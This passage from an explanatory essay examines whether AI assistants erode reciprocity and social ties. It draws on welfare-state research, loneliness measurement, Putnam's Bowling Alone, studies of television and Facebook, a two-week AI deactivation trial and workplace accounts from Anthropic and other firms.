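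Most broader comparisons point the other way. Arts and van Oorschot (2005), in *The social capital of European welfare states*, found little sign that welfare states generally crowd out social capital. A later study, *The welfare state and social capital in Europe*, separated how generous a welfare state is from how large it is. Social capital was higher in countries with more generous welfare states and somewhat lower in countries with larger ones, but the link with size was much weaker.

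People may also direct their help elsewhere. De Wit (2017) found in *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* that people in generous welfare states are more likely to donate to charity. Where governments spend more on health and social protection, donors tend to turn to causes such as the environment, international aid and the arts. AI optimists expect a similar shift once machines take over practical help.

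*European feelings of deprivation amidst the financial crisis* (Reeskens and van Oorschot, 2014) offers a way to reconcile these results. It found that people in generous welfare states get fewer resources from the people they know because fewer people there are in hardship. This supports the second link of the claim about AI, that people ask others for help less when their needs are met elsewhere. But the high trust in many of the same countries suggests that fewer requests needn't damage society as a whole.

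However, these comparisons can't show that welfare creates trust. People who already trust each other may be more willing to vote for generous benefits, in which case Denmark or Sweden might have had plenty of social capital even with a smaller welfare state. National averages can also hide losses among particular groups, such as the people in Karnataka who were unlikely to borrow.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

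The microfinance study gives a reason to worry about people who don't use AI. Parents may linger at the school gate partly to ask each other about forms, teachers and head lice. If most of them start asking an AI assistant instead and go straight home, a father who has never used one will find fewer people to talk to. The effect should be weaker where people have to meet anyway, as parents do when they collect their children, than where meeting is optional, as it is at a tea shop.

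AI also covers many needs at once. Microfinance replaced only credit, and villagers still had all their other reasons to see each other. An AI assistant removes a larger share of the occasions when acquaintances help each other, and in the repeated-favour model this makes them more likely to stop helping each other altogether.

Few office workers, however, rely on a colleague for anything as important as the help that got villagers in Karnataka through a bad month. Nikolov and Bonci point out that a long history of public benefits has gradually eroded informal help in rich countries. AI may therefore have less mutual help to replace in those countries.

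An AI assistant doesn't require weekly repayments that leave its user with less to give. It is more like the savings accounts in Kenya, because its user can draw on it to help others, such as an uncle with his tax return. But the uncle may soon have his own assistant. AI could therefore increase help between people while only some of them use it, and reduce that help once nearly everyone does.

The evidence from welfare states is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because public benefits differ from a chatbot subscription in two ways. Benefits lift people out of hardship, which may leave them with more time and money for others, and citizens pay for the benefits together.

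AI alone also provides no money or physical care. It can explain a hospital letter to a woman with a broken ankle, but somebody else has to drive her to the appointment and walk her dog. Needs like these should help to preserve ties with family and close friends. They may do less to preserve ties with acquaintances if Blau is right that trust starts with small favours, because few people would ask a neighbour for a lift to hospital if they had never asked that neighbour for anything before.

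## Loneliness and social capital before chatbots

Long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Americans were spending more time alone and trusting each other less. Survey results conflict on whether they were also becoming lonelier. These trends matter because people could easily blame AI for changes that were already under way.

### How researchers measure loneliness

Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1978, and researchers still use it widely. The current version has 20 questions, including how often people feel left out or feel that nobody really knows them well. It never uses the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Large surveys often use a three-question version that asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer is worth one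 to three points, so scores run from 3 to 9.

Other surveys ask people directly how often they feel lonely. DCMS, the British government's culture department, uses both methods in England. Its *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) found that 7% of people aged 16 and over felt lonely often or always, and 9% scored 8 or 9 on the three indirect questions. The cut-off makes a bigger difference than the method. Because 56% of people scored 3 or 4, counting everyone above 4 as lonely to some degree would raise the figure from 9% to 44%.

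The answer options also affect how many people report being lonely. Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, used data from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers with an average age of 56. When asked whether they often felt lonely, 19% said yes. In the DCMS survey, 6% of people aged 50 to 64 said they felt lonely often or always. The volunteers answered years earlier and may differ from the general population, but the answer options probably also contributed to the gap. UK Biobank asked for a yes or no, so people who would have picked "some of the time" in the DCMS survey had to choose between the two.

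Figures for young people vary even more. In November 2026 the American research organisation NORC found that 48% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were lonely, according to International Business Times' *Young Americans Are Twice As Likely To Feel Lonely As Seniors* (2026). In England, 9% of people aged 16 to 24 feel lonely often or always. Young Americans may well be lonelier than young people in England, but they are unlikely to be five times as lonely. Researchers can therefore tell whether loneliness is rising only by comparing answers to the same question in the same survey from year to year.

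### Prevalence, and the estimate of 871,000 deaths

*From loneliness to social connection* (2025), a summary of findings by the World Health Organization (WHO) Commission on Social Connection, estimates that about one in six people worldwide felt lonely between 2014 and 2023. Loneliness was most common among teenagers aged 13 to 17, at 21%, and least common among older men, at just under 10%, according to Anderson's *Loneliness, Social Isolation Linked to 871,000 Annual Deaths, WHO Finds* (2025).

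Loneliness was also more common in low-income countries (24%) than in rich ones (11%). In a newer Gallup poll, conducted in about 140 countries in 2025, 23% of people said they had felt lonely for a lot of the previous day. According to Roser's *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries*, the average was 28% in countries with a GDP per person below $5,000 and 16% in those above $40,000.

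People in poor countries generally have less insurance and public welfare, so they rely more on relatives and neighbours, yet they are lonelier than people in rich countries. This is some evidence against the idea that needing other people protects against loneliness, but poverty might outweigh any benefit of relying on each other. WHO notes that poverty can leave people with less time and fewer places to meet, and Anderson adds that it can push them to migrate, which breaks up their networks.

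WHO also links loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year between 2014 and 2019. No death certificate gives loneliness as the cause, so researchers usually estimate such numbers with an attributable fraction. This combines the share of people who are lonely, p, with their risk of dying relative to everyone else, R:

fraction of deaths = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Suppose p is 11%, in line with the low levels of loneliness among older people, who account for most deaths, and R is 1.14, the result of a review of 86 studies cited in *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection*. The fraction is then 1.5%, or about 850,000 of the roughly 56 million deaths each year in that period. WHO may have used different inputs, but this calculation shows how a modest difference in risk can produce such a large number.

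The formula assumes that loneliness causes all of the extra risk. If half of it came from illnesses that both shorten lives and keep people at home, R would be 1.07 and the estimate would fall to about 430,000.

### Does loneliness itself make people ill?

The best-known evidence comes from *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), which combined 148 studies that had followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving. For example, if 67% of poorly connected people survived, 75% of well-connected people would.

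The link was much stronger for some aspects of social life than for others:

| What the studies measured | Odds of survival, compared with people who lacked it |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of social involvement combined | 1.91 times |
| A larger social network | 1.45 times |
| Not feeling lonely | 1.45 times |
| Believing that help would be available | 1.35 times |
| Having received help | 1.22 times |
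| Not living alone | 1.19 times |

The last two results could be due to chance. Receiving help may look less useful than it is because people who get a lot of help are often already ill. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also excluded studies of the support people give to others, which is half of reciprocity, so the comparison can't show whether being needed helps people live longer.

*Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality*, a second review by Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues (2015), covered 70 studies and more than three million people. It linked loneliness to a 26% higher risk of death, social isolation to 29% and living alone to 32%, according to *Beyond clinical risk*. Unlike in the 2010 review, people's health at the start of the studies made a clear difference to the results, which suggests that earlier illness may explain part of the link.

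Later reviews suggest that isolation affects the risk of death more than loneliness does. The review of 86 studies linked loneliness to a 14% higher risk and isolation to a 35% higher risk. Another review, of 90 studies, linked isolation to a 32% higher risk, using results adjusted for as many other causes as possible, according to the British Psychological Society. If that is right, a technology that makes people feel less lonely without giving them more company may do little to lengthen their lives.

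Hilliard and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly. They first looked for statistical links, adjusting for factors such as income and disability. Then they compared siblings, who share much of their upbringing and some of their genes. Finally, they used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on people inheriting genetic variants more or less at random. If people with variants that make loneliness more likely also have more depression, loneliness may cause depression. This inference fails if the same variants cause depression in some other way, which is a real risk with something as far removed from biology as loneliness.

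All three methods suggested that loneliness causes depression, self-harm and unhappiness. Depression also seemed to cause loneliness, so each may make the other worse. The researchers found no consistent evidence that loneliness causes heart disease, stroke or type 2 diabetes. For example, its link with stroke disappeared once they allowed for disability and a difficult childhood. However, many estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Lonely people were more likely to die in both the ordinary and the sibling comparisons, but the genetic estimate was too imprecise to show whether loneliness raises the risk of death.

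Two other studies suggest that loneliness does shorten lives. One measured loneliness repeatedly in more than 11,000 women over 18 years and concluded that it raises the risk of early death, according to the Centre for Mental Health. The other, *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* (Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues, 2026), compared 28,944 patients whose medical records mentioned loneliness or related problems with the same number of similar patients. The first group's death rate was 52% higher in the first year and 29% higher over five years.

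The American result is hard to interpret. The researchers counted patients with codes for burn-out, living alone or difficulty adjusting to a new stage of life, none of which is the same as loneliness. A doctor may also be more likely to record such a problem when a patient is already in serious trouble, which could explain why the extra risk was highest in the first year. The evidence that loneliness harms mental health is much stronger than the evidence that it causes particular physical diseases.

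### Is there a loneliness epidemic?

In 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, declared an epidemic of loneliness and isolation. The evidence for growing isolation is fairly good, at least in the United States. According to *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, American men spent an average of 268 minutes a day alone outside work in 2003 and 312 minutes in 2022. Women's time alone rose less, from 282 to 297 minutes. The *World Happiness Report 2025* found that in 2023 about one in four Americans had eaten all their meals alone the previous day, up 53% since 2003.

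More time alone doesn't necessarily mean more loneliness, though. Among middle-aged and older Americans, loneliness fell between 1998 and 2018, according to *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?*. In Sweden, *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found no clear trend in older people's loneliness between 1992 and 2021, or in their isolation between 2002 and 2021.

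The trend looks worse for young people. *Is Loneliness in Emerging Adults Increasing Over Time?* (Buecker et al., 2021) combined UCLA Loneliness Scale scores from studies of young adults between 1976 and 2019 and found that average loneliness had risen by 0.56 SD, a moderate increase. *Worldwide Increases in Adolescent Loneliness* (Twenge et al., 2021) found that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. Twenge and colleagues suspect that smartphones contributed because they spread over the same years, but other things changed in that period too.

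In England, the share of people of all ages who often or always feel lonely was 5% to 6% in the years up to 2017/18 and has been about 7% since 2018/19. "Epidemic" therefore seems the wrong word for adults as a whole, but young people do seem to have become lonelier before chatbots arrived. The English figures have not jumped since ChatGPT appeared. That makes a large effect on the whole population unlikely, but a national average could easily hide harm to some people, especially if others benefited.

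### Putnam's case that Americans stopped joining in

Loneliness surveys measure feelings, while the political scientist Robert Putnam focused more on what people did together. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), he argued that American social capital had been shrinking since the 1960s and 1970s. The title comes from his finding that the number of bowlers grew by 10% between 1980 and 1993 while league bowling fell by 40%. League bowlers meet the same people every week, many of whom they might not otherwise know.

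He found similar declines in many other activities. Americans invited friends to their homes 14 or 15 times a year in the 1970s but only eight times by the late 1990s. They also went to fewer club and public meetings, and fewer of them thought most people could be trusted.

Putnam roughly estimated that pressures of time and money, including those on two-career families, caused about a tenth of the decline, and that suburban sprawl and long commutes caused another tenth. He attributed about a quarter to electronic entertainment, mostly television, and perhaps half to the gradual replacement of a generation of keen joiners, who had grown up before or during the Second World War, by children and grandchildren who took part less. These causes overlap, because the younger generations were also the first to grow up with television.

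If AI affects people in the same way, surveys of today's adults could miss much of the effect. Most adults formed the habit of asking other people for help and giving it before they had an AI assistant, and they may keep it. Children who have always had an assistant might never form that habit.

Putnam's case against television depended largely on correlations. Each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with roughly 10% less civic activity, but people with little to do may watch more television. Viewing isn't always solitary either. Dunatchik and Jacobs (2020), in *Technology and Social Isolation Among Older Adults*, found that people aged 65 and over in the United States and Britain spent only about half of their viewing time alone.

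Other critics questioned whether social capital had declined at all. The political scientist Everett Ladd argued in *The Ladd Report* (1999) that Americans had moved to new groups instead of dropping out. Membership of the national parent-teacher association fell sharply, for instance, but many schools had set up independent parents' groups that weren't included in its figures. In *Is Social Capital Declining in the United States?* (1999), the sociologist Pamela Paxton analysed surveys from 1975 to 1994 and found that people trusted each other less over time, but that there was no general decline in membership of associations.

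The sociologist Claude Fischer concluded in *Still Connected* (2011) that Americans had dinner at each other's homes less often than in the 1970s but kept in touch in other ways, and that the number of people they felt close to had changed little. He also challenged a famous finding that the share of Americans with nobody to confide in had roughly tripled between 1985 and 2004, because he thought the change was too large and sudden to be real. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues cited that finding in 2010 as evidence of growing isolation, but later researchers showed that some interviewers had recorded suspiciously few names of confidants, perhaps because each name led to more questions.

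These critics weaken Putnam's account without overturning it. Trust did fall, and some regular ways of meeting became less common. But people who stop meeting in one place may start meeting in another, so a decline in one kind of contact doesn't by itself show that ties have weakened. If AI leads people to ask each other for fewer recipes, researchers would need to check what else they do together.

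### Trust, volunteering and friendship since then

Americans' trust in one another has fallen since the early 1970s and has not recovered. In 1972, 46% said that most people can be trusted, compared with 34% in both 2018 and 2023–24, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025).

Helping has held up better. The share of Americans who volunteered through an organisation fell from 30% in 2019 to 23% during the pandemic, then recovered to 28% in 2023, according to a survey by the US Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering. More people help informally. About 54% exchanged favours with their neighbours in 2023, up from 51% in 2021. ChatGPT was too new in 2023 to have had much effect, but this is one of the few regular surveys that measure reciprocity directly, so future rounds could show whether neighbours are exchanging fewer favours.

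The evidence on close friends is less clear. In *The State of American Friendship* (2021), Daniel Cox of the Survey Center on American Life reported that 12% of Americans had no close friends, up from 3% in a 1990 Gallup poll. But the Gallup poll was conducted by telephone and the 2021 survey online, and people may be more willing to admit online that they have no friends. A 2023 Pew survey found that 8% had no close friends.

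Who people's friends are may matter as much as how many they have. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social Capital I*, studied 21 billion Facebook friendships among 72 million American adults. People from the richer half of the population made up 39% of friends among the poorer half and 71% among the richer half. The researchers estimate that children from poor families would earn 20% more as adults, on average, if they grew up in counties where they were as likely to have richer friends as the average child from a richer family. Volunteering and tightly knit groups of friends were not as strongly linked to children's later incomes.

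This study shows a correlation, which doesn't prove that the friendships cause the higher incomes. If they do, AI could help or harm poorer people. An assistant can tell a girl who knows nobody with a degree how to apply for a scholarship. But if another girl asks the assistant instead of a friend's mother who is a lawyer, she may lose an acquaintance who could later have recommended her for a job.

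### What television, the internet and Facebook did

Some studies of earlier technologies come closer to showing cause and effect. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java for *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009). Mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby, so he could compare similar places with different numbers of channels. Each extra channel led people to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, and villages had about 7% fewer social groups for each extra channel. People with better reception also trusted others less.

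This is some of the best evidence that a technology can displace contact between people. Olken also checked whether village government suffered, by looking at what happened in village meetings and estimating how much money went missing from a local road-building project. Better reception had no measurable effect on either, even though social groups had declined, so this part of the study counts against the fourth link of the claim about AI.

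Research on the early internet is another reason not to assume that harm will follow or last. In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers and internet access to 73 families in Pittsburgh. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that heavier users talked less to their families, their social circles shrank slightly, and they became lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), most of these harms had faded. In a second group, who had recently bought a computer or a television, internet use was mostly associated with better social lives. But the benefits went mainly to outgoing people and those who already had plenty of support, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

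Kraut's studies were weaker tests than Olken's because the families chose how much to use the internet, and people who were already becoming lonely might have gone online more. One explanation for the change is that more of the participants' friends and relatives came online in those years, so the internet became a better way to reach them. An AI assistant doesn't become a better way to reach friends when they get one too. It might even reduce contact, since those friends would have fewer questions to ask the user.

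In a randomised trial reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 1,700 American Facebook users to stop using the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their overall wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news.

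In one trial, people who gave up Facebook spent more time with other people but didn't become clearly less lonely. The improvements were mostly in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression. A much larger trial before the 2020 election found even smaller benefits. People who gave up Facebook felt better by about 0.06 standard deviations, and those who gave up Instagram by about 0.04.

These trials provide a useful benchmark for judging AI. Heavily used technologies had real but small effects on wellbeing, at least over a few weeks. The trials are less useful for studying reciprocity, because when one person gives up Facebook, their friends are still on it, and old habits don't return in a month. They can't measure the effects of a whole town changing how it keeps in touch, which Olken measured. Zhao and colleagues later used the same deactivation design to study AI assistants.

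### Feeling less lonely with nobody to rely on

Loneliness and isolation overlap little. In UK Biobank, the correlation between them was only 0.13, which means isolation accounted for less than 2% of the variation in loneliness. The measure of isolation was crude, covering only visits from friends and family and the number of people in the household, but even a better measure would be unlikely to correlate closely with loneliness.

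Measures of loneliness can miss mutual dependence. WHO's definition of social connection includes both the support people give and the support they receive, such as having someone to call when the car breaks down. The three-question loneliness scale covers neither. The full UCLA scale covers whether people have someone to turn to, but none of its 20 questions is about whether anyone turns to them.

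A widow who scores 8 on the short loneliness scale might start talking to a companion chatbot every evening, feel less left out, and see her score fall to 5. Joining a choir might have lowered her score by just as much, but there she would probably also have met someone who could keep her spare key and who might ask her to feed the cat over Easter. The chatbot doesn't give her anyone to exchange such favours with.

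A high loneliness score can also mislead, because a lonely person may still have strong ties to others. A man who looks after his father and two small children, with perhaps a sister who takes over on Sundays, may still feel very lonely. Talking to an AI at midnight could make him feel better without his losing any of those ties.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask about the help people give and receive as well as their feelings. Researchers who surveyed villages in Karnataka asked residents who lent them kerosene and who came to them for advice. Those studying AI could ask participants whom they had asked for a favour in the past month and who had asked them for one.

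## Asking an assistant instead of a friend or colleague

Daniel Deceuster, a marketing director at an American nonprofit, used to message a designer when he needed to turn a rectangular logo into a square one. Now he asks Claude or ChatGPT and often has the result within seconds. In *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social*, he tells the journalist Aki Ito that he and his colleagues get more done than ever, but that he deals with them about half as much as before, which he finds sad.

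Deceuster had nothing against the designers, but once he no longer needed to write to them, they also stopped talking about whatever else might have come up. This kind of practical displacement happens largely because asking a person takes more effort than asking an assistant.

### Why people ask the assistant first

A colleague may be busy, may think less of someone who asks an obvious question, and may expect a favour in return. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* that people weigh these drawbacks against the value of the help, a choice known as the help-seeker's dilemma. The drawbacks are much smaller when people ask an AI assistant.

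Neil Ripley, a communications executive, called Google's chatbot "the colleague with no drama" in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025). He doesn't have to work around its time zone or workload, and it won't gossip about him for asking a stupid question. According to MIT Sloan, Eric So and two other researchers found that people are more likely to take professional questions to an AI model when they feel embarrassed, for instance about credit card debt.

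Not owing anyone for help bears most directly on reciprocity. Chow and colleagues describe a study by Jiajing Zhai and Jiayu Gina Qu in which workers who got help from AI instead of colleagues felt less indebted and more independent, which led them to ask AI for more help later, so the habit may reinforce itself.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who misses the small debts people incurred by helping each other. The employee described work and life before AI as "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running, each of which left "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee saw each request to it as a lost attempt to work with another person.

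People who ask an AI instead of a friend or colleague don't seem to owe the AI anything. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on cooperation with AI, distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to repay it. It also reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial.

Help from AI can still be uncomfortable. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that unrequested help from an AI system can threaten people's self-image and put them off using the system. Deceuster and Ripley mostly avoid this problem because they decide when to ask.

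Some of the awkwardness of asking a colleague for help may be useful. Jessica Reif, who studies the effects of AI on teamwork, told Ito that these exchanges used to require trust and a willingness to show vulnerability. In Blau's account, colleagues come to trust each other by taking small risks of this kind.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on whether practical use of AI reduces contact between people comes from the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which ran from May to July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of these, 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes.

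The researchers randomly assigned 306 of these people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. They chose one day rather than none partly to keep the comparison group from dropping out and to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

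Participants answered questions about their loneliness, mood and social lives before, during and at the end of the trial. On most days they also reported how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table shows how much more each measure changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group.

| What participants reported | Difference | Statistically significant? |
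|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Feeling that they had social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Number of people they dealt with each day | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with their social contact | +0.14 SD | No, narrowly |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |

An effect of 0.10 SD is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. Mood and general wellbeing showed no clear change. But the differences in daily contact and time spent socialising grew as the trial went on, so a longer break might have had larger effects.

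Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was now 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. Its members also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been clear when the trial ended.

At the end of the trial, the researchers asked the two-week group to describe in their own words how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the comments described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a negative or mixed change. In 7.7% of comments, people said they had turned to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

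### How much the trial can prove

The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. Those who gave up AI for the full two weeks earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for one day, and may have wanted to believe the effort did them good. But if this had affected all their answers, their reported mood and general wellbeing should have improved too.

It is harder to rule out a narrower bias, in which people who overstated how far they had cut back on AI also overstated how much they saw their friends. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, a difference of 0.43 SD. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't clearly differ in messages sent or time spent chatting. Some may have cut back on other assistants, and the records varied too much to settle the question.

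Drop-out may also have skewed the results. About 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group had less money at stake. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make giving up AI look more beneficial than it was.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in drop-out can't easily explain the whole result. If the one-day group had lost people at the same rate as the two-week group, about 37 more would have stayed. Their absence could create a gap of 0.10 SD only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed, which would be a lot in two weeks. The researchers also reweighted the data to allow for drop-out and got similar estimates.

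Zhao and colleagues found a drop in loneliness of about 0.1 SD, but they designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. The follow-up estimate of 0.16 SD is even less precise and isn't good evidence that the benefit grew.

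About a fifth of the people who finished the two weeks broke the rules at some point, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of giving up AI completely. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not reflect well on its product.

### Was it the favours or the screen time?

Even if giving up AI did make people less lonely, the reason may have been that they spent less time on their devices, not that they asked others for help. In 9.2% of comments, people credited the improvement to having more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less, slightly more than the 7.7% that mentioned turning to people for help. People who gave up Facebook in earlier trials also saw more of others, although Facebook doesn't answer questions the way an assistant does. A third group that gave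 up another screen activity, such as watching videos, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

People who used AI for more hours a day didn't benefit more from stopping, although they had more time to gain, which suggests that screen time isn't the main cause. But loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. We would expect both results if AI replaces requests to other people, because a question that takes half a minute to type can replace a half-hour phone call, and someone who has used an assistant for three years has had longer to lose the habit of calling. However, people who joined ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

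The researchers also tested whether changes in participants' social lives explained the effect. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after the first week tended to be less lonely at the end. But the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to socialise more, so something else could have caused both changes.

The 7.7% figure probably understates how many people asked others for help. The researchers asked how participants' social lives had changed, not whom they had gone to for advice, and few people would think to mention asking someone about a boiler. However, giving up AI for two weeks can also give people a reason to contact each other that they wouldn't have if they had never used it. A man might call his sister, for example, and explain that he can't look up a recipe because he is in an experiment.

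As a test of reciprocity, the trial has the same limitation as the Facebook trials, because the participants' friends didn't change their own habits. A participant might have asked a friend for help with a letter, but the friend had no new reason to ask for anything in return. The effect might be larger if a whole group of friends gave up AI together. The follow-up also didn't measure how much people saw of each other, so nobody knows whether the extra contact lasted once participants could use the assistants again.

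### Does AI free up time for other people?

Zhao and colleagues found that people who lost their AI assistant saw more of other people, and their working hours didn't clearly change. If AI were freeing people to spend more time together, as optimists expect, losing the assistant should have led them to work longer hours or see less of their friends.

This is evidence against the optimists' argument, but two weeks is a short time. People can put off a tedious report until they have their assistant back, or write a worse one. The trial could also have missed a small increase in working hours.

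Hours may also have stayed the same because people use the time AI saves to do more work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task but producing considerably more. They also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. The company couldn't tell where the saved time had gone, but at least some of it probably went into this extra work. An engineer who finishes early may well start another project instead of seeing a friend.

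### Would workers still ask a colleague?

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI for a task makes people less inclined to ask a colleague about it. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing part of a presentation due that day, while a colleague worked on another part. Most participants read ten short scenarios, two in which they did the task alone and eight in which they used an AI assistant. After each scenario, they rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback.

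Across 2,444 of these evaluations, using AI lowered the intention to seek help by 0.24 points on average. This is equivalent to about one in four people lowering their rating by a whole point. Participants also felt less connected to the colleague, by 0.25 points. The fall in help-seeking depended on the task:

| Task | Fall in intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Thinking of ideas for new products | 0.41 points |
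| Improving a draft | 0.26 points |
| Checking whether one's view of a past project is reasonable | 0.17 points (could be chance) |
| Finding out what competitors have launched | 0.12 points (could be chance) |

AI made the least difference to fact-finding, although assistants do it well. Participants were less inclined to ask a colleague about facts than about anything else, so AI had few such conversations to replace. Some said they didn't want to bother people with questions they could answer themselves. People have usually brainstormed together, but one participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers.

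Whether colleagues could see the exchange mattered much more than whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it, which made no clear difference. In some scenarios, the worker used the assistant in a shared workspace where the whole team could read the conversation. Intentions to seek help were 0.31 points lower when workers used AI privately than when they used it in the shared workspace.

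Half the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so a rough calculation gives a fall of about 0.39 points for private use and 0.09 for shared use, compared with using no AI. Most of the loss came from private use, which is how most people use AI now. Participants explained that colleagues who could read the conversation would already know the background and could see that the person asking had made an effort first.

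Shared workspaces might work less well in a real office than in the scenarios, which left out the awkwardness of letting colleagues see what one doesn't know. Some workers might avoid a shared assistant for that reason. A colleague might also have to read forty messages before finding the question. Chow and colleagues warn that this would shift the work of explaining a problem from the person who needs help to the person who gives it.

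The study's main weakness is that it relies on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Everyone saw scenarios both with and without AI, so they could have guessed what the researchers were testing. The participants also used AI regularly and broadly trusted it, whereas sceptics might still go to a colleague first.

The order of the scenarios also can't explain much of the 0.24 points, unless people treated the very first scenario differently. That one never involved AI, and the AI scenarios came about two places later on average. Ratings fell by only about 0.009 points with each scenario, so order accounts for roughly 0.02 points, and the researchers adjusted for it.

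### What workers report

Evidence from real workplaces is mostly self-reported. When Anthropic interviewed 53 of the staff it had surveyed, many said they now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One said they now asked Claude 80–90% of their questions. Another said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, although they still went to colleagues for the crucial remainder.

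These figures may be less dramatic than they sound, because the first employee also said they now asked far more questions in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks sixty in total, 85% of them to Claude. Colleagues still get nine. In cases like this, most questions to an assistant are new ones that nobody would have asked a person, and the claim about AI fails at its first step, that people ask an assistant instead of each other.

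About half of those interviewed said they worked with their teams as much as before. Others said they dealt with colleagues less, and disagreed about whether this was good. One was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. Another liked working with people and found it sad to need them less.

Anthropic's staff are unusual because they had early access to the company's tools and work for the firm that sells them. They also knew their employer could see who had said what, which might have led them to praise Claude too much. This makes their complaints about losing contact more believable.

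Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, said the work could start to feel like "a lonely experience" because everyone spent so much time with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In response, her team began holding hackathons and lunches at which engineers program in pairs, and she considers both a success (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*).

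Research in other companies has also linked AI to loneliness. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia, using surveys, a field experiment and a simulation. Employees who worked more often with AI tended to feel lonelier, and lonelier employees slept worse and drank more alcohol after work. UC Today's *Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work* mentions a 2025 study in which working with AI increased loneliness, which in turn increased emotional fatigue.

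But Tang and colleagues also found that employees who worked with AI more felt a greater need for human contact and helped their colleagues more. They think people who lack company look for it, much as hungry people look for food, and that working with an AI system raises the same expectations as working with a person but doesn't satisfy them, so people look for contact elsewhere. Both the loneliness and the helping were stronger among people who worry about being abandoned.

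If this is right, AI could partly correct the isolation it causes. However, the studies appeared in June 2023 and describe AI systems that respond to everyone in much the same way. Today's assistants are better company, so their users may feel less need to seek out a colleague. People can also help only if somebody needs it. In an office where everyone asks an assistant first, a lonely analyst who is eager to help may find that nobody has a question.

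How people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it. Ito reports that Cisco found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did. The coaching company BetterUp found less team coordination among workers who went to AI for the feedback they used to get from mentors and managers. But workers who used AI to prepare for dealing with people, such as by rehearsing a difficult conversation with a boss, had more contact with colleagues than a year earlier. AI use wasn't randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so workers who already distrusted their team may have preferred to ask a machine.

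### The case for fewer interruptions

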